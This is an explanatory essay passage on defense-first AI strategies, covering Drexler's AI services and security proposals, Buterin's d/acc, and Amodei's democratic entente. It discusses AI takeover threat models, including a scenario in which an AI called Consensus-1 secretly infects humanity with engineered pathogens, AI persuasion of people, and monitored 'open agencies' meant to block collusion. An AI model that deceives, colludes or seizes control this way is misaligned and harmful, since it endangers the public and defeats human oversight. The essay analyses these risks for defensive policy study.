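# Using advanced AI for defense first, from AI services to d/acc, the entente and cyber defense programs

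## Drexler's proposal to build security services before rival agents appear

Defense-first strategies for artificial intelligence (AI) are plans to apply each new AI capability to protection before others can use it to attack. An AI system that finds software flaws or designs drones is useful to both attackers and defenders, so it may matter a lot who uses it first and for how long. Four such strategies have appeared since 2019. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed using very capable AI services to build strong defenses before dangerous autonomous systems exist. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to speed up protective technologies without handing them to a central authority, an approach he calls defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has argued for an "entente" of democracies that gains a lead in AI and uses that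 lead for security. Some AI developers now give cyber defenders first use of their strongest models.

Drexler's proposal is the oldest and most abstract of the four. According to *About the Author*, on the site that carries his essays, he began in molecular systems engineering, with a 1981 paper and doctoral research at MIT that he published as *Nanosystems*. His writing on AI reflects some of that background, as it focuses more on what people could build than on what they will build.

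### Services, agents and the order of arrival

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) disputes a picture of advanced AI that owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In that picture, a single AI system improves itself, becomes more capable than everyone else and pursues whatever goal it happens to have. Writers on AI safety call such a system an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent. Drexler wrote the report as a series of Google Docs between late 2016 and late 2018, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, published them together as a technical report.

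In Drexler's proposal, an AI service performs a bounded task for a user, with limited resources and time, and pursues no open-ended goals of its own. His standard example is machine translation, where the system takes in text, returns a translation and stops. Such a system could draw on more history and chemistry than any human knows and still do nothing but translate. An agent, by contrast, pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions along the way. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Drexler counts stable, task-focused agents among the things that services can supply. He wants to do without agents that have both open-ended goals and broad freedom to act in the world.

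Drexler calls performance "superintelligent-level" when it is well above the best human performance at a task. The label applies to individual tasks, so a system can be superintelligent-level at translation and useless at everything else. In his model, which he calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general intelligence comes from combining services, including services that build new services. Drexler argues that advances in AI let people automate human tasks bit by bit. Because AI research consists of human tasks, advances in AI speed up AI research without requiring a system that rewrites itself.

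Drexler concludes from this that strong general capabilities can precede AGI agents, the first of four claims in his section on security. He writes that services "will (or readily could)" come first, but he also holds that advanced services would make AGI agents easier to build. Progress in services would therefore both create a period for preparation and help to end it, and the CAIS model does not determine how long that period lasts.

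### Why a prepared world might survive a superintelligent agent

The second claim is that people could use superintelligent-level AI services to strengthen defensive stability. Drexler starts from the security dilemma, an old problem in international relations. Most defenses can also be used to attack, so a state that arms for protection alarms its neighbors, who arm in turn. Nuclear deterrence is the clearest example, since it relies on offensive weapons for protection. Drexler imagines "impartial, genuinely defensive" security services, designed by AI, that keep people physically safe whatever hostile actors may prefer. In his view, people could direct bounded AI services to design and operate these defenses, without needing an AGI agent with good values.

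Third, Drexler claims that unopposed preparation makes those defenses strong. Bostrom had argued that an agent with almost any final goal would seek resources and security, because these help with nearly everything. Drexler replies that civilizations have the same reasons to seek them, and that with advanced AI they could mobilize enormous resources for their own protection. "Unopposed" here has to mean only that no superintelligent agent yet exists to interfere, since rival governments do exist and can interfere a great deal.

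Drexler's most useful contribution is a distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers". Bostrom had used "superpower" for an area in which a superintelligence might excel to the point of dominance, such as hacking, strategic planning, social manipulation or economic production. An agent has the hacking superpower, for example, only if its hacking capability substantially exceeds that of everyone else combined. No two agents can therefore hold the same superpower at once, since each would have to outdo the other. A supercapability, by contrast, only has to be enormous by present standards.

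Superintelligence guarantees supercapabilities, but it yields superpowers only if R has stayed small. An agent that would overwhelm the world of 2019 might be one strong hacker among many if defenders had already worked with superintelligent-level services for years. Drexler therefore accepts that unaligned superintelligent agents (agents whose goals conflict with human ones) may appear, but denies that they must take over.

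The logic is sound, but keeping R large only blocks a takeover and does not rule out a lesser catastrophe. Superpowers depend on an agent's share of the world's capability, but the harm an agent can do does not always depend on that share. A group with a thousandth of the world's skill in biology might still release one very bad pathogen. To cover that case, Drexler needs his fourth claim, that strong defenses can constrain problematic agents, and the four measures he attaches to it.

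### Four measures, on a power grid

Drexler describes the measures in general terms, so the example here is not his. Suppose the operators of a regional power grid fear a superintelligent agent that would black out the region for months.

Drexler's proposal begins with a design competition, held before any rival agent exists. In simulation, a red team of AI services looks for attacks and a blue team proposes protections. Drexler would have the simulated physics favor the attacker and give the defenders as large an advantage in quantity as they like. In a contest over a power grid, the red team might start with every password and with drones that never break down, while the blue team gets forty spare transformers where the region now keeps two. If the red team finds that it can wreck a generator by disconnecting it and reconnecting it out of step with the grid, the blue team could propose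 a relay that physically cannot close out of step, whatever command it receives. The contest continues until the red team can find no attack that would cut power for more than a day. Drexler wants the search to come close to exhausting what technology allows, at least on paper. This is difficult because the results would not show which attacks the red team had missed.

The next step is early deployment, in which the operators install the relays, stock the transformers and replace the control software before any superintelligent system exists that could stop them. Drexler links this step to Bostrom's idea of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Here it would mean giving every utility the relay design and keeping the red team's file of attacks secret. Drexler adds that practical operating systems with mathematically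 proven security guarantees already exist. He calls those guarantees unhackable, which is a little too strong, because a proof covers only the software and the assumptions its makers wrote down. It doesn't protect against a bribed engineer. Deployment is also the slow step, because an AI service might design a transformer in an hour, but a factory still has to build it.

The third measure is surveillance, which Drexler limits to the "physically-oriented" kind. Defenders collect enough information to put a reliable upper bound on what untrustworthy actors could physically do. For the grid, they could bound the electrical load that a hostile party could switch at once, perhaps by taking over car chargers and heaters. If the grid can withstand a sudden change of 3 gigawatts, and monitoring shows that no untrusted party controls more than 1, the operators don't need to assess anyone's intentions.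 A very cautious estimate of 10 gigawatts would also be safe, but it would lead to unnecessary restrictions, and Drexler asks for bounds that avoid them.

The security measures themselves come last, and they act when a threat nears the bound. A crude measure would ban connected chargers, while a better one would build a random delay into each charger so that a million of them cannot switch in the same second. Drexler says only that good design could "presumably" make mild measures like the delay possible.

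Superior intelligence gives an attacker little advantage against equipment of this sort, because persuasion has no effect on a relay. An agent might still persuade a technician to remove the relay, so the competition has to include attacks on people. This makes the exercise more difficult than securing machines alone.

### The questions Drexler set aside

Somebody has to read those meters and enforce those delays worldwide. Drexler says his analysis raises more questions than it can explore, including enforcement, the entrenchment of constitutional orders and the possible coexistence of different systems of law. He also leaves open the path of transition, or how powerful, risk-averse actors might come to see their interests as close enough to act together. Earlier in the same section, he sets aside human perceptions, preferences and objectives altogether. This is reasonable for a sketch of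 what is technically possible, but it leaves out most of the politics that a strategy would need to address.

Drexler more firmly rejects the alternative that many of his colleagues had in mind, in which one extremely powerful agent with human values takes control of the world and runs it well. He thinks it is impossible to define human values in a way that people would generally accept, or to build a system that they would trust to optimize the world. He also thinks that any attempt to take control, open or stealthy, would risk provoking powerful actors into striking first. He thinks physical security avoids these problems because it requires much less. For example, people who disagree about what makes a good life can agree that nobody should cut off their city's power.

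That reply answers the first objection well but the other two less well. A worldwide system of surveillance and enforcement also needs trust, and a state that sees a rival installing one may act before it knows whether the system is impartial.

### How the proposal changed after 2019

Large language models developed in ways that Drexler had not anticipated. Looking back in 2023, he thought that the services model still fitted the facts quite well, but he conceded that general agentic systems now seemed more directly accessible than he had believed. He expected people to build them even though he saw little value in doing so. He also expected misaligned humans, whether irresponsible, malicious or power-hungry, to be the dominant threat. He did not revisit the section on security, but his concession weakens its first claim, because if agents are easier to build, services will exist for less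 time before rival agents appear.

Drexler later made his answer to the problem of control more concrete by proposing "open agencies" in place of opaque, unitary agents. He described how they would divide the work in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay of January 2025. Competing models propose plans and criticize each other's, and humans choose among them. Specialized systems then carry out bounded pieces of the chosen plan, while others monitor the work and report. He argues that the individual components need not be trustworthy, because many diverse systems with adversarial roles and limited communication would have difficulty colluding. He recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish this idea around 1990. The essay also argues that defenses are needed because an AI system that behaves perfectly does not protect against people who build one that misbehaves.

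Drexler made a larger change to the proposal's timing and politics. In 2019 he wrote of early deployment as if civilization would act together. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, from December 2024, the actors are rival great powers that change course late. He treats a reversal of current policy as unrealistic. In his account, governments keep competing while analysts plan coordinated defenses that each side can verify, and leaders adopt the plans when the risks of the race become too plain to ignore. He thinks changes in military posture might then take years, or in some scenarios months. He also warns that a power that grew confident of winning the race could invite a preemptive strike.

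The late pivot depends on what Drexler calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, produce and deploy complex systems quickly and at scale. He argues that with enough of it, whether a technology favors offense or defense matters much less, because that question assumes roughly equal deployments and defenders could build far more. If factories, permits and trained crews stay slow while AI systems improve quickly, the pivot will come too late, and his 2019 proposal for early deployment was the better plan. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of his essay series, Drexler writes that he expects AI to break or bypass most such bottlenecks, which is a conjecture about industry as much as about AI.

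In *Coercive Cooperation* (May 2025), Drexler tries to address the transition he had left open. He presents the choice facing two powers as a stylized payoff table. If both seek defensive stability, each gains 95. If only one seeks domination, it gains 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, each gambles on gaining 100 or losing 100. If a power's chance of winning that gamble is p, its expected payoff is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, which exceeds 95 only when p is above 0.975. A power would have to be almost certain of victory to prefer the race to a mutual settlement, and Drexler argues that no power can be that certain.

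On the same numbers, however, a power that knows its rival will cooperate still does better by cheating, 100 against 95. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to defect although both would gain by cooperating. Verification and standing defenses have to remove the temptation, and on these figures they need not be very good. If a bid for domination fails with probability q, and failure has a payoff of −100, the bid is worth 100 − 200q, which drops below 95 once q passes 2.5 percent. But Drexler concedes in a footnote that his figures reflect material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". If the winner's payoff is 150 instead of 100, the required chance of failure rises to 22 percent.

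Drexler would use pressure to get both sides to negotiate, and he prefers warning them about the outcome of an arms race to threatening punishment. He also calls it a truism that advanced AI resources can thwart anything if "properly positioned". His example is a system that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and intervenes before anyone can make a pandemic organism. He admits that such a capacity for intervention immediately suggests dystopia, but answers that any realistic way of governing power will need advanced AI too. That may be so, but it leaves open whether a government should accept the monitoring. An automatically generated summary on the forum post *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists how a world with such abilities could fail as one of the questions he leaves underexplored.

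### Three questions, and the matter of descent

The gaps in Drexler's proposal suggest three questions to ask of later ones. The first is whether bounded services, agents, or people with better tools would act. The second is who would control them, and the third is what right the controllers would have to use them on people who never agreed. Drexler answers the first at length. He leaves the second open because he considers automated AI research compatible with both central and dispersed control. On the third, he offers little beyond the hope that security services will be impartial and the outcomes widely approved. Wide approval of an outcome does not establish legitimacy, which is the right to impose it.

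Buterin, Amodei and the AI developers all share Drexler's preference for getting defenses in place first, though this alone doesn't show that they took it from him. Buterin's view is the closest match. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticizes a well-known scenario in which one AI system rises to godlike power, because it has the leading system's capabilities surge while everyone else's stay roughly the same. Drexler makes nearly the same point about superpowers. He also uses similar vocabulary, with "differential acceleration" appearing in the subtitle of a March 2025 essay in *AI Prospects*, but without a stated link to d/acc.

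Drexler's proposal resembles the three later strategies, but only an acknowledgment or a citation would show that it influenced them. There is a small trace of influence in forum discussion, where a commenter on *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* credits Drexler with a point about how verification changes the balance of offense and defense. Drexler claimed little originality. He wrote in the preface to his report that he had made little effort to assign credit, and that ideas which seem natural or familiar very likely have uncited antecedents. For early deployment he does cite Bostrom, and anyone who had read Bostrom could have arrived at a defense-first strategy without reading Drexler's report.

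## Defensive accelerationism and its case for defense without a central authority

Buterin's d/acc adds a political condition to differential technology development by requiring that the protective technologies not give a central authority more power. He set this out in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, November 2023), a reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who trusted markets to build technology and called for more enthusiasm about it. Buterin shared much of that enthusiasm, but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that progress will not go in the right direction if it is driven by profit alone.

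The "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and "differential". In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the researcher Michael Nielsen (2023) saw Buterin's essay as a synthesis of ideas that people often think are in tension. Some of that tension remains. For example, a government might protect people faster by taking more control, so Buterin needs a reason why defense and decentralization belong together.

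### Why easy defense favors free societies

Buterin's main reason comes from geography. In *My techno-optimism* he points to Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power and voters settle major questions by referendum. He credits its survival partly to good political strategy and partly to mountains. He says the same of Zomia, the Asian highlands whose peoples, in the account of the anthropologist James C. Scott, long lived outside any state. He contrasts these places with the open Eurasian steppe. In his view, small self-governing communities can last without a strong protector where invasion is hard, but he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest where it is easy.

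These examples are selective. Castles also made defense easy, and they mostly helped the lords who owned them. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), Buterin asks for defense like Switzerland's rather than like medieval feudalism's. Easy defense helps freedom only if ordinary people can have it too, so the argument depends on who owns the defenses as much as on the technology.

Buterin also favors defense because he thinks dispersed groups reward good things fairly well but punish bad ones poorly, which is why even democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board. He concluded this after advising Gitcoin Grants, which funds public projects through quadratic funding, a formula in which the number of supporters counts for more than the size of their gifts. After a dispute over money going to Twitter influencers, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's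 funding, and lots of people hated the idea. Defensive technology reduces how often anyone has to decide whom to punish. Governments have less need to pursue each hacker if the internet is secure, or people who spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly.

Buterin thinks AI makes defense without a central authority more urgent because it removes an old limit on rulers. A large empire has too few loyal officials to watch everyone, as in the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away". Buterin notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar tools would let a 500-person elite control a country. He therefore wants technology that keeps people safe "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'".

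### Four domains of defense

Buterin divides defense into the world of atoms and the world of bits. The world of atoms includes large-scale physical defense and biological defense. In the world of bits, he separates cyber defense from information defense by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers cases where they usually agree, such as someone breaking into a wallet, and information defense covers cases where they often cannot, such as a misleading political post.

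In the physical domain, he thinks people underrate resilient infrastructure compared with missile defense, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. A town with its own solar panels, batteries and basic manufacturing could hold out longer, and that equipment is of little use for attacking others. He also cites Starlink, the satellite network that kept Ukraine online, though it fits his program less well because a single company owns it and can cut off service.

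Biological defense begins with indoor air. Infected people breathe out particles that linger in a room. Filters remove these particles, and far-UVC lamps (ultraviolet lamps meant for occupied rooms) inactivate the viruses in them. Both work against pathogens that nobody has identified yet and require no action from the people in the room. Vaccines then protect people against pathogens that still get through. Buterin wants vaccine designs published so that local facilities everywhere can make the vaccines and outsiders can check them.

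For cyber defense he relies heavily on formal verification. Programmers write in mathematical language what a program must and must not do. They then prove that it complies for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try.

He also relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove a statement without revealing anything else. Suppose a website's operator wants to let each citizen of a country register only once. The government has already signed every digital passport with a secret key. A citizen's phone computes a proof that it holds a passport with a valid signature, and sends the operator only the proof. The proof includes a code computed from the passport and the site's name, which would be the same if that citizen tried again, so the operator can reject a second registration. The operator learns that a new citizen has registered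 but not which one, and still has to trust the government not to issue passports to people who don't exist.

Buterin's favorite example of information defense is Community Notes, on the social network X. Users write notes on posts they think are misleading, and other users rate the notes. The larger political camp would win a simple vote, so the algorithm favors notes approved by people who usually disagree. If 900 people on one side like a note and 100 on the other reject it, it would normally stay hidden, while a note with 60 supporters on each side could appear. The drawback is that a true note may never appear if one camp refuses to accept it.

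### The outbreak of 2042

Buterin combines several of these tools in a short story set in 2042. News of a new virus arrives, and prediction markets (where people bet on future events) put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60 percent. Laboratories publish the virus's genetic sequence within a day, and owners of pocket air testers download an update to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine will follow within weeks. At first, most people just rely on filtered air. Later, about 60 percent of them wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. The outbreak is over after two months, without anyone having ordered a lockdown.

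The story depends on R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If 1,000 people have the virus and R is 2, the next round has 2,000 cases and the tenth has about a million. If R is 0.8, the rounds shrink to 800, 640 and 512, and the total approaches 1,000 / (1 − 0.8), or 5,000. An outbreak ends if R stays below 1, even though some people still infect others.

Buterin gives no value of R for his virus, so suppose it starts at 8 and clean air cuts it by a factor of four, to 2. If 60 percent of infected people then stay home and infect nobody, R falls to 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, and the outbreak ends. If only 40 percent stay home, R is 1.2 and cases keep rising. The voluntary approach works in this example, but only by a small margin.

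In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin applies similar arithmetic to a deliberate attack. In the scenario's bad ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered pathogens in 2030 and then triggers them. Buterin estimates that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, and he gives a range of perhaps 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles. But a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so after a tenfold cut each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others. His claim holds only if the reduction is near the top of his range and almost everyone adopts the measures.

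Buterin's argument doesn't require a complete defense, though. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a reason not to attack if there is a good chance the attack would partly fail. He also argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest AI can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

That helps only if the second-strongest AI works for people, and Buterin acknowledges such conditions. Local authorities would have to run physical security without all coming under Consensus-1's control. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every defense at once, and it must not persuade people that defending themselves is pointless. To counter persuasion, he proposes that each person have a locally running AI that acts in their interest and points out manipulation. He thinks it could help even if it were somewhat weaker than the AI doing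 the persuading. If not everyone has one, he would settle for politicians, civil servants and programmers having one.

Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting down every attacker requires someone to watch everybody, and a powerful AI could take over that surveillance.

### What goes wrong when one part is missing

Buterin argues for combining defense, decentralization and acceleration by considering what happens when each is left out. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the movement that wants technological progress as fast as possible. People who want acceleration and decentralization but care little about defense hold a similar position, except that they also want progress to be widely dispersed. Buterin thinks their approach may avoid a dictatorship by one feared group, but that wherever attack is easy, either a catastrophe happens or somebody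 offers protection and never gives up power.

Buterin also does not expect a balance among many AI systems to maintain itself. He cites Ethereum, where developers worked to stop any one program from running most of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, which Buterin credits to deliberate effort rather than the market. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported a February 2026 post in which he still objected to "undifferentiated acceleration".

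Others want defense and acceleration under central control. At the extreme, Bostrom imagines a world in which everyone wears a surveillance device. Buterin replies that the central authority is often the source of the danger. He cites Covid, where governments funded risky virus research that may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The first example depends on the virus's origin, which is unsettled. Governments also paid for much of the vaccine development, so central action had a mixed record in the pandemic.

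Buterin found a more direct sign of public distrust in nine small polls he ran on social media. He asked whether people would rather see one body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. A majority chose delay every time, whichever company, government or international body he named, and in seven of the polls delay won by at least two to one. His respondents were not a random sample of the public.

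In November 2026, Buterin made the same argument against AI companies that consider themselves careful. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) criticizes a strategy that the writer Scott Alexander calls "plan C". Under that plan, safety-minded companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin considers this functionally the same as openly nationalist plans to win the race, although he grants that its supporters are trying hard to do right.

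According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin argued that several groups following plan C would end up racing one another, each treating the others' faster work as a threat. He suggested a "transparent sandbox", in which custodians in different countries would each hold part of a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), so that no organization could easily control the whole model. Somebody would still have to decide when to combine the parts, so in cases like this Buterin is dividing central authority more than removing it.

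Buterin last contrasts his position with that of people who want decentralized defense but slower technology. He says delay does enormous harm, and points to the rise in life expectancy over the past century, which continued through two world wars. He adds that in a world without a totalitarian government, whoever cheats on a slowdown gets ahead. He accepts that restraint has worked for a time in some fields, including nuclear weapons.

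Buterin's optimism about repair rests on cases such as smog and the ozone layer, where one generation of technology caused a problem and people deliberately used the next to fix it. People had decades to fix those problems. Buterin treats AI as different because it could end humanity, and in 2025 he considered a "soft pause" on industrial AI hardware in response to the objection that it might arrive within a few years.

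### Making owners pay for insecure equipment

Buterin prefers liability to other forms of regulation. Under liability, people can be sued for certain harms they cause. He likes it because detailed rules go out of date. For example, SB-1047, a failed California bill, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

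He would first hold users liable, because they decide what an AI system does. This would encourage developers to build tools that follow their users' intentions, since customers would not want to be liable for actions they didn't intend. Because some users have no money or can't be identified, he would extend liability to the companies that offer AI as a service and those that develop it. He compares this to a tax on control, under which people may build things they don't control, but those who keep control should use some of it for the public's purposes.

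Buterin's most original suggestion is to hold owners liable for equipment that an AI takes over in the course of a catastrophe. Suppose an AI hacks the old, badly protected computer that runs a biology company's DNA synthesizer, then makes part of a dangerous virus. The victims could sue the company, even though it never used the AI. Every owner of a synthesizer, data center or drone fleet would then have a reason to secure it in advance, and no agency would need to inspect them all.

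Liability gives owners the weakest incentive to prevent the largest disasters. If a company worth $50 million causes an outbreak that does $50 billion of damage, the victims can recover at most a thousandth of their losses. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of the disaster each year, the expected damage is $50 million a year, but the owner's expected loss is only $50,000, and the owner would base spending on prevention on the smaller figure. Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap if insurers had enough money and inspected the equipment, though an insurer that can refuse cover becomes a kind of regulator. Buterin also concedes that liability doesn't restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

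### Who has paid for defense

The best-funded work is in biology. In 2021, Buterin helped direct a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, to two organizations. CryptoRelief began with India's Covid emergency and moved on to long-term medical research there. Balvi funds riskier projects against airborne disease, which must be open source. They include far-UVC research, air-quality monitoring, the vaccine groups RaDVaC and PopVax, and EPIWATCH, which looks for early signs of epidemics in public data. Some of this work began before Buterin coined the name d/acc, as did Community Notes and most of the security software he praises, so these examples illustrate the idea better than they show what it has achieved.

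After the 2023 essay, others took up the name. In 2024, Rob Wiblin interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, and directed listeners to "def/acc", a program for founders at the startup investor Entrepreneur First. That autumn, Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, hosted a full "d/acc Discovery Day" with speakers on all four domains and on neurotechnology. Buterin was pleased that people from different fields seemed interested in each other's work. By October 2026 he had committed $40 million to secure hardware, biodefense and cybersecurity, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*.

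d/acc projects are hard to fund because a company that gives away its designs and controls no bottleneck has trouble charging for them. Buterin admitted in 2025 that the leading projects in most d/acc fields were proprietary. Under one of his remedies, "deep funding", jurors answer small questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to project C, and by how much. He thinks people answer such questions better than global ones. In a well-known study of a global question, for example, people offered roughly $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Competing AI models then estimate the remaining comparisons, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight.

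*AI Tools for Existential Security*, published by the research organization Forethought in 2025, makes a related proposal. It recommends speeding up AI applications that lower existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. These include tools for forecasting and judgment, tools that help rivals negotiate, and tools for specific dangers, such as automated research on making AI safe. Even a small speed-up could matter if a protective application then arrived before the danger it addresses. The proposal applies differential development within AI, and it doesn't depend on Buterin's condition about central power, because a government could use a negotiation tool as readily as a village could.

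### Tools that serve attackers too

Many technologies help both attackers and defenders, which makes it hard to accelerate only defense. A program that finds software flaws helps companies repair them and thieves exploit them. Buterin first responds that a principle can be useful even when some cases are unclear. People disagree about whether high taxes reduce freedom, for example, but still find the concept of freedom useful. Nuclear weapons favor attack, and he considers nuclear power roughly neutral.

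This is a good answer for air filters, which are hard to use against anyone. It is much weaker for AI, because general-purpose models are central to the program rather than unclear cases at its edge. Buterin expects them to speed up everything else.

He argues that the effect of an excellent tool for finding software flaws depends on who has it. Attackers will find many flaws if only they have it, but if everyone does, developers can run it before they release a program and leave attackers little to find. This argument applies better to new software than to the old software already running in hospitals and power stations.

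In October 2026 Buterin added a different answer, which is to limit what a model can do instead of who may use it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had left advanced offensive hacking material out of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1. According to iProUP, Buterin approved and wrote that discriminating between uses is much less serious than discriminating between users. He feared a society in which nationality and credentials determined which models a person could use.

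An earlier model in the family, Kimi K3, suggests how large the difference might be. British and American government testers found that it scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2 percent. The comparison cannot show how much of that gap came from choices about training data. Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can alter, so an attacker could try to train the missing skill back in, a kind of retraining Buterin has called a speed bump.

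A model that knows little about attacks will probably also be worse at finding flaws, which would hurt defenders. Buterin can partly avoid this problem by relying on formal verification, where the model proves that a program is sound without needing to break it.

### Where attack may stay cheaper

In some domains, attackers may keep their advantage no matter what defenses are built. For example, one group can release a pathogen in an afternoon, while protecting every building takes years. Buterin concedes that his biological measures don't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules) or killer drones the size of mosquitoes. He argues that neither would give an attacker a sudden, complete victory, and that it is clearer how to defend against them symmetrically.

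He told Wiblin that a single domain where offense has the advantage is not a failure in itself, because stronger defenses elsewhere can compensate. He said that cannons made castles useless, but that it isn't clear physical warfare as a whole favors attack more now than it did a thousand years ago.

Strong defense in one domain can make up for weak defense in another only if the attacker has to get past both. An AI with no laboratory might have a 10 percent chance of hacking into one and then a 50 percent chance of making a working pathogen there. Its overall chance would be 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent, and better computer security would lower it further. A human group with its own laboratory wouldn't need to hack one, so its chance would be 50 percent. Good cyber defense therefore helps a lot against the AI but hardly at all against the group, which Buterin's biological defenses would have to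 stop by themselves.

Buterin is most confident about software. He wrote in 2025 that the endgame of cybersecurity strongly favors defense, citing a downward trend in flaws per thousand lines of code. The trend came from a survey he had an AI research tool compile, so it is weak evidence for such a broad claim. By September 2026 he had a better argument, that if AI can prove famous mathematical theorems, it can also prove that a complicated program is secure. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* also reported his main reservation, that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still leave out something important.

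The same mathematical ability could weaken cryptography, which protects data by relying on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A proof that a program is secure usually assumes that those problems are hard. If an AI finds a fast solution, the proof remains valid but the program is no longer secure. Ahmed Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* that Buterin himself warned of this in October 2026.

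Less than two months later, American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in the field, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*. The US government and companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematical problems. A company can order its engineers to make that change, but changing a decentralized network means persuading thousands of independent operators and users. The Ethereum Foundation aims to make its network's base layer quantum-resistant by 2029.

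## The entente and its case for a democratic lead in AI

Unlike Buterin, who wants nobody to hold a commanding position in AI, Amodei wants democracies to hold one because he thinks autocracies will otherwise take it. He proposed this in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, mental health and poor countries. The essay has about two paragraphs on the entente, which he calls his "current guess" at the best way to keep democracies ahead.

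Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In Drexler's terms, these are agents rather than services. Drexler hoped that people would build defenses before such agents existed, whereas Amodei expects companies to build the agents within a few years and worries about who will have them first.

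### The argument in five steps

The essay presents the strategy as continuous prose, but it separates into five steps:

1. Powerful AI gives whoever leads in it a large military and economic advantage. Democracies that fall behind could find themselves overpowered.
2. Nothing guarantees that AI will favor democracy. Amodei expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he sees no similar tendency toward freedom or peace. It will probably make propaganda and surveillance much better, and autocrats rely on both.
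3. Democracies should therefore form a coalition and get clearly ahead, even if only for a while. They would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.
4. The coalition would use its lead as both a stick and a carrot. The stick is "robust military superiority". The carrot is a share in the benefits of AI, which the coalition would offer to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy.
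5. As the coalition grows, its worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by taking the same bargain, in which they stop competing with democracies, receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a superior foe.

Amodei hopes the entente strategy could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He says it would be very difficult to achieve.

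The fifth step is the hardest to believe. A rival government would compare the bargain with what it expects from continuing to compete. Suppose it has a chance p of catching up, and values success at 100 and failure at −50. Competing is worth 100p − 50(1 − p), or 150p − 50. If the bargain is worth 40 to the government, it should accept whenever p is below 60 percent. The coalition's lead lowers p, its military strength makes failure worse, and its offer makes the bargain more attractive, so all three give the rival more reason to accept.

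But a country's rulers decide whether to accept, and the bargain may be worth much less to them than to their people. In the same essay, Amodei hopes that uncensored AI will help dissidents everywhere. He imagines a superhuman version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, "in everyone's pocket". A dictator who expected such an AI to come with the medicines might value the bargain at −20, and would then accept only if p were below 20 percent. Promoting democracy therefore increases the lead the coalition needs before an autocrat will settle.

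### RAND, Aschenbrenner and other versions

Amodei says in a footnote that a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organization, is titled "entente strategy" and lays out roughly the plan he describes. RAND does not seem to have published a paper under that title, so Amodei's short passage became the version that people quote. The physicist Max Tegmark quoted most of it the same month in *The Hopium Wars*, where he attributed the term to both Amodei and RAND and called the strategy a "suicide race".

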